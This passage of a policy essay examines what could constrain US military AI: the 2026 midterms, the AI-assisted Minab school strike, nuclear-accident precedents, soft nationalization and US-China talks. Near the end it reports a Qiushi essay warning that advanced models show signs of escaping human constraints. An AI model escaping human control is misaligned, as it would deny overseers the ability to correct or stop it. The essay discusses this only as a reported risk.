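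This administration's conduct may be a poor guide to how other governments would act. Trump and Hegseth made the dispute ideological and personal, and another president might have changed suppliers quietly. Vincent notes that the government normally reserves this label for foreign adversaries. The United States also has several leading AI companies, so it could manage without one of them. A country with a single national champion would have a stronger reason to compromise with it. But if the appeals ruling stands, later administrations will have the same power over contractors.

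## How strong opposition would have to be

The Pentagon punished Anthropic without any pressure from voters. Voters could act on AI themselves in November 2026, when they elected a new Congress. Democrats won both chambers, taking at least 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm WilmerHale.

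### The November 2026 midterms

Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local votes on the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped build them.

AI's effect on people's choice of candidate is less clear. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a panel that AI came last among the issues that drove votes, at 1 per cent. In an October NBC poll, 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Yet *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results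 are compatible because voters who can name only one issue may choose prices or President Trump and still consider AI a major factor.

The best evidence on salience comes from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republicans in its exit polls opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election had favoured faster AI adoption. That figure means little without the equivalent share for Republicans who kept their seats, because the party as a whole leaned towards data centres and was losing for many other reasons. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. According to the magazine Reason, this may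 be because Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart.

The election weakened one of the industry's defences, because members of Congress now have less reason to fear its money. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the campaign fund backed by AI investors, lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered. By Gage's count, groups that wanted stricter rules outspent the industry's groups by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

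Very little of this concerned weapons. WilmerHale lists the candidates' main AI issues as lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI and found that the two parties' average views were close on national security but sharply different on data centres. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts the inquiries lawmakers say they want into ten categories, none specifically for military AI. But WilmerHale expects the new majority to examine how the Pentagon uses AI and what limits apply.

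### What the new Congress could do

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. With 55 seats, Senate Democrats would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Such a law might not restrain the Pentagon's suppliers if it included a military exemption, as the EU's does.

President Trump could also veto an AI bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. In 2019 Trump vetoed a resolution to end American support for the war in Yemen, and the Senate fell well short of overriding him. Hashim thinks Trump might sign an AI bill after such a heavy midterm defeat, but Trump is unpredictable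 and this is a guess.

A presidential veto can stop Congress from banning a weapons programme, but it can't make Congress fund one. The House alone can leave the money out of a spending bill, and a president who vetoes that bill also loses the other money in it. In June 1973 Nixon vetoed a bill that would have cut off funds for bombing Cambodia. Congress kept attaching the restriction to money he needed, and he accepted an August cut-off.

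The new majority could therefore stop a lot of work on AI weapons without Trump's consent, but it has shown little sign of wanting to. Senior Democrats such as Jack Reed have tried to limit these weapons while supporting the programmes. The party may not act together anyway. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect it to divide because so many different kinds of Democrat won.

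### Whether a disaster would bring severe curbs

Some people expect a disaster to succeed where campaigning has failed. The pseudonymous writer lc made this argument on the forum LessWrong in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), using the example of Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear power station where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The accident did not clearly kill anyone, yet lc argues that the regulation that followed made new American reactors too expensive to build. If an AI laboratory killed large numbers of people, lc expected a still harsher response because the public would have a company to blame, unlike after a natural pandemic.

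A commenter called burmesetheater replied that military nuclear work had enjoyed "general immunity against real regulation". A government might likewise respond to an AI disaster by stopping the public from buying powerful chips while AI laboratories kept operating.

The history of the 1980s mostly supports burmesetheater. The commission that tightened the rules for power stations had no authority over the Navy's reactors or the plants that made warheads, and the Energy Department's defence spending rose sharply that decade. Three Mile Island is also a weaker precedent than lc suggests, because electricity companies had been cancelling reactors for years before the accident as costs rose and demand slowed.

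But military nuclear work was not completely immune. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the Energy Department shut down a plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, that shared some features with the Soviet one. In 1988 it stopped its remaining weapons reactors, in South Carolina, over safety problems. The following year the FBI raided Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made the plutonium cores of warheads, to look for environmental crimes. The plant stopped making cores a few months later and never resumed.

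These plants endangered Americans who lived nearby, and the government could manage without them because it already had plenty of warheads and the Cold War was ending. The government could similarly keep using existing targeting software after closing the laboratory that wrote it, although software goes out of date much faster than warheads do.

lc also compared the likely response to an AI catastrophe with the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American intelligence agencies gained money and powers. If that comparison is right, a disaster could restrict commercial laboratories and enrich military ones, especially if people blamed a foreign enemy's AI. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, doubted that the public would even know whom to blame. He imagined experts arguing for a year over whether AI had caused a nuclear explosion, by which time the disaster would no longer be news.

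### The school strike in Minab

Something similar has happened since the strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, slightly fewer than the Friends Committee did, and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

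The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so AI's part in the strike is still unsettled. The site had changed, but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded American forces in the Middle East, said AI had helped with the targeting but he believed a person had made the final decision.

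If these accounts are right, a human analyst using the same outdated record might have chosen the same building. But a slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph, and the military values Maven largely for its speed. If a person did approve this strike, a rule requiring human approval for every strike would not have saved the school.

In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In June Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

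In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quoted a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The programmes still grew in the months after the strike, as Maven gained users and the Pentagon announced its Autonomous Warfare Command.

Minab is strong evidence that a disaster abroad with a disputed cause is not enough to stop this work, but much weaker evidence about a disaster that kills Americans at home. The Pentagon controls most of the evidence about Minab, and the president's party ran the committees that could compel it to hand over documents. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027, so the political effects of the strike may not be over.

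### Dependence on civilian industry

Public anger unrelated to weapons could still weaken the laboratories that make them. Military AI relies on models that companies develop mainly for civilian customers, and on those companies' engineers, investors and data centres. If a boycott over children's safety cost OpenAI a tenth of its annual revenue, the company would lose about $2.5 billion, more than 12 times the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon contract. It would have less to spend on its next model, which the military would also have used.

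Opposition to data centres could have a similar effect. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors the day after the midterms that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. Technology shares fell sharply. But the warning concerned future capacity, not the computers the military already uses. Revell reported that analysts still expected heavy investment in AI in 2027.

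The government can also use the Defense Production Act to give the military first claim on scarce computing power. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres. Local zoning has little force on federal land, though the data centres would still need a source of electricity.

A general backlash could even push companies towards weapons. A company losing subscribers would have more reason to want a dependable government customer, and engineers laid off from chatbot work might accept jobs they would once have refused. A general backlash would therefore most likely make military AI more expensive and slow its improvement over several years.

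### Soft nationalization

A government could try to escape this dependence by taking over a laboratory, but outright seizure is legally difficult in the United States. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expected the US government to take a less drastic approach, gradually gaining control over AI laboratories while leaving them privately owned. The government could require security clearances, place officials inside a company, restrict whom it sells to, or buy some of its shares. Engineers would still earn commercial salaries, but the state would have a lot of influence over what they worked on.

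The Pentagon has already demanded the right to use the AI models it buys for any lawful purpose, and in 2025 it became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines the rare earths used in magnets. In 2026 the Senate's defence committee responded to such investments by seeking limits on them, an oversight board and regular briefings (Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). The senators evidently wanted to supervise the Pentagon's power to invest rather than abolish it.

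State money would help a laboratory survive a boycott or a divestment campaign, but it would not stop engineers from resigning, and some might resign because of the state's involvement. The government would also have to replace a lot of private capital. Congress has been unwilling to provide most of the money the Pentagon wants for drones, so it might well balk at paying for frontier models too.

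Soft nationalization would also make a laboratory more dependent on politicians. A company with millions of customers can survive a hostile vote in Congress, but one that relies on federal money might not. The arrangement therefore protects a laboratory most when legislators do not share the public's anger.

### Restraint by rivals

Governments would have less reason to protect AI weapons if their rivals gave them up too. In the two-state game, mutual restraint could last if each side expected it from the other. The United States and China have taken some small steps in that direction. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

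Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

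Even if it were put in writing, such a promise would require the laboratories to change little. A person was probably involved in the decision to strike Minab. The two countries would also struggle to check on each other, because a drone that needs an operator's permission to fire can look identical to one that does not. The agreement might still reduce the fear that drives both programmes, particularly if the incident channel worked in a crisis.

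The United Nations has held talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They work by consensus, so any participating country can block an agreement. The negotiators had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, which did not have to be a binding treaty. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023 but declined to support a later one. A large group of countries could write their own treaty outside the talks, as countries did for landmines, but the states with the most advanced AI weapons would probably not join.

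In 2018, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. However, it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons that nobody could switch off and that learned by themselves in ways people did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and continue nearly all of its own work.

### Public opinion in China

Chinese respondents rated all six military uses in the nine-country survey more favourably than Americans, Britons or Germans did. Some Chinese respondents may have been cautious about criticising the army to a stranger, but there is no obvious sign that many were hiding opposition.

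The Chinese government sometimes gives way to the public. In August 2016 residents of Lianyungang, a port city, protested for several days against a possible plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and the city suspended the project. In late 2022 the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks of protests in several cities, although the spread of the virus and the damage to the economy had also made the policy hard to sustain. In both cases people objected to something that directly affected their lives.

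A campaign against AI weapons would be much harder to organise in China. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in a 2013 study that Chinese censors often tolerated harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead people to act together. Campaigners could not vote the leadership out and would have little chance of learning what a military laboratory did. A Chinese company would find it very difficult to imitate Anthropic, since a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Restraint is more likely to come from the leadership itself.

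This is why an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, attracted attention in November 2026. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

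The essay is good evidence that people near the top of the party take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, or at least want to be seen to do so. It is not evidence that the Chinese public demanded anything, and a warning in a journal does not bind the army. The party could respond to such fears by holding back, or by controlling its laboratories more closely while it keeps building weapons. Leaders who insist on the party's command of the army still have their own reason to distrust weapons that act without orders.

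### Three levels of opposition

Suppose two-thirds of Americans come to disapprove of AI weapons but hardly any change their vote. This is close to the situation in 2026, except that people view most military AI more favourably. Every protection would hold, and the government would barely need the stronger ones. Secrecy and existing exemptions would keep most of the work out of public view. Congress might require a person to approve each strike, and a general AI company might publish stricter principles, but neither would interrupt much work.

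If customers boycotted the leading AI companies for two years and a quarter of the companies' engineers refused military work, legal immunity would not bring back the customers, and the police could not force the engineers to write software. Protection for individual companies would probably fail first. Some companies would leave the military market, while others would move their willing engineers into a separate firm, much as MIT spun off its missile laboratory.

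Government money and suppliers such as Palantir and Anduril, which have few consumers to lose, would keep the programmes going. The programmes would suffer most where they depend on the newest language models, because the Pentagon could no longer count on other companies to help as they did when it replaced Claude. The government might also buy shares in a struggling laboratory, which would keep it open but could lead more engineers to leave.

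In the most severe case, a swarm of military drones might malfunction during an exercise and kill 300 people in an American town. Investigators would trace the deaths to a targeting model, and voters would elect a Congress determined to stop such weapons. Funding would be the first protection to fail, because Congress has to renew it. The work would not stop at once, since the Pentagon can normally commit research money over two years and procurement money over three. If opponents also had two-thirds of both chambers, they could override a veto, repeal the exemptions and let victims sue the manufacturers. Moving the work to a government laboratory would not protect it, because the laboratory would need money from the same Congress.

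Even this Congress would probably let some AI weapons work continue. Few legislators would want to scrap software that shoots down incoming missiles, and if China were still building drone swarms, many would prefer safer American swarms to none. Congress would be more likely to ban the type of weapon that failed and ruin the company that made it than to close every laboratory.
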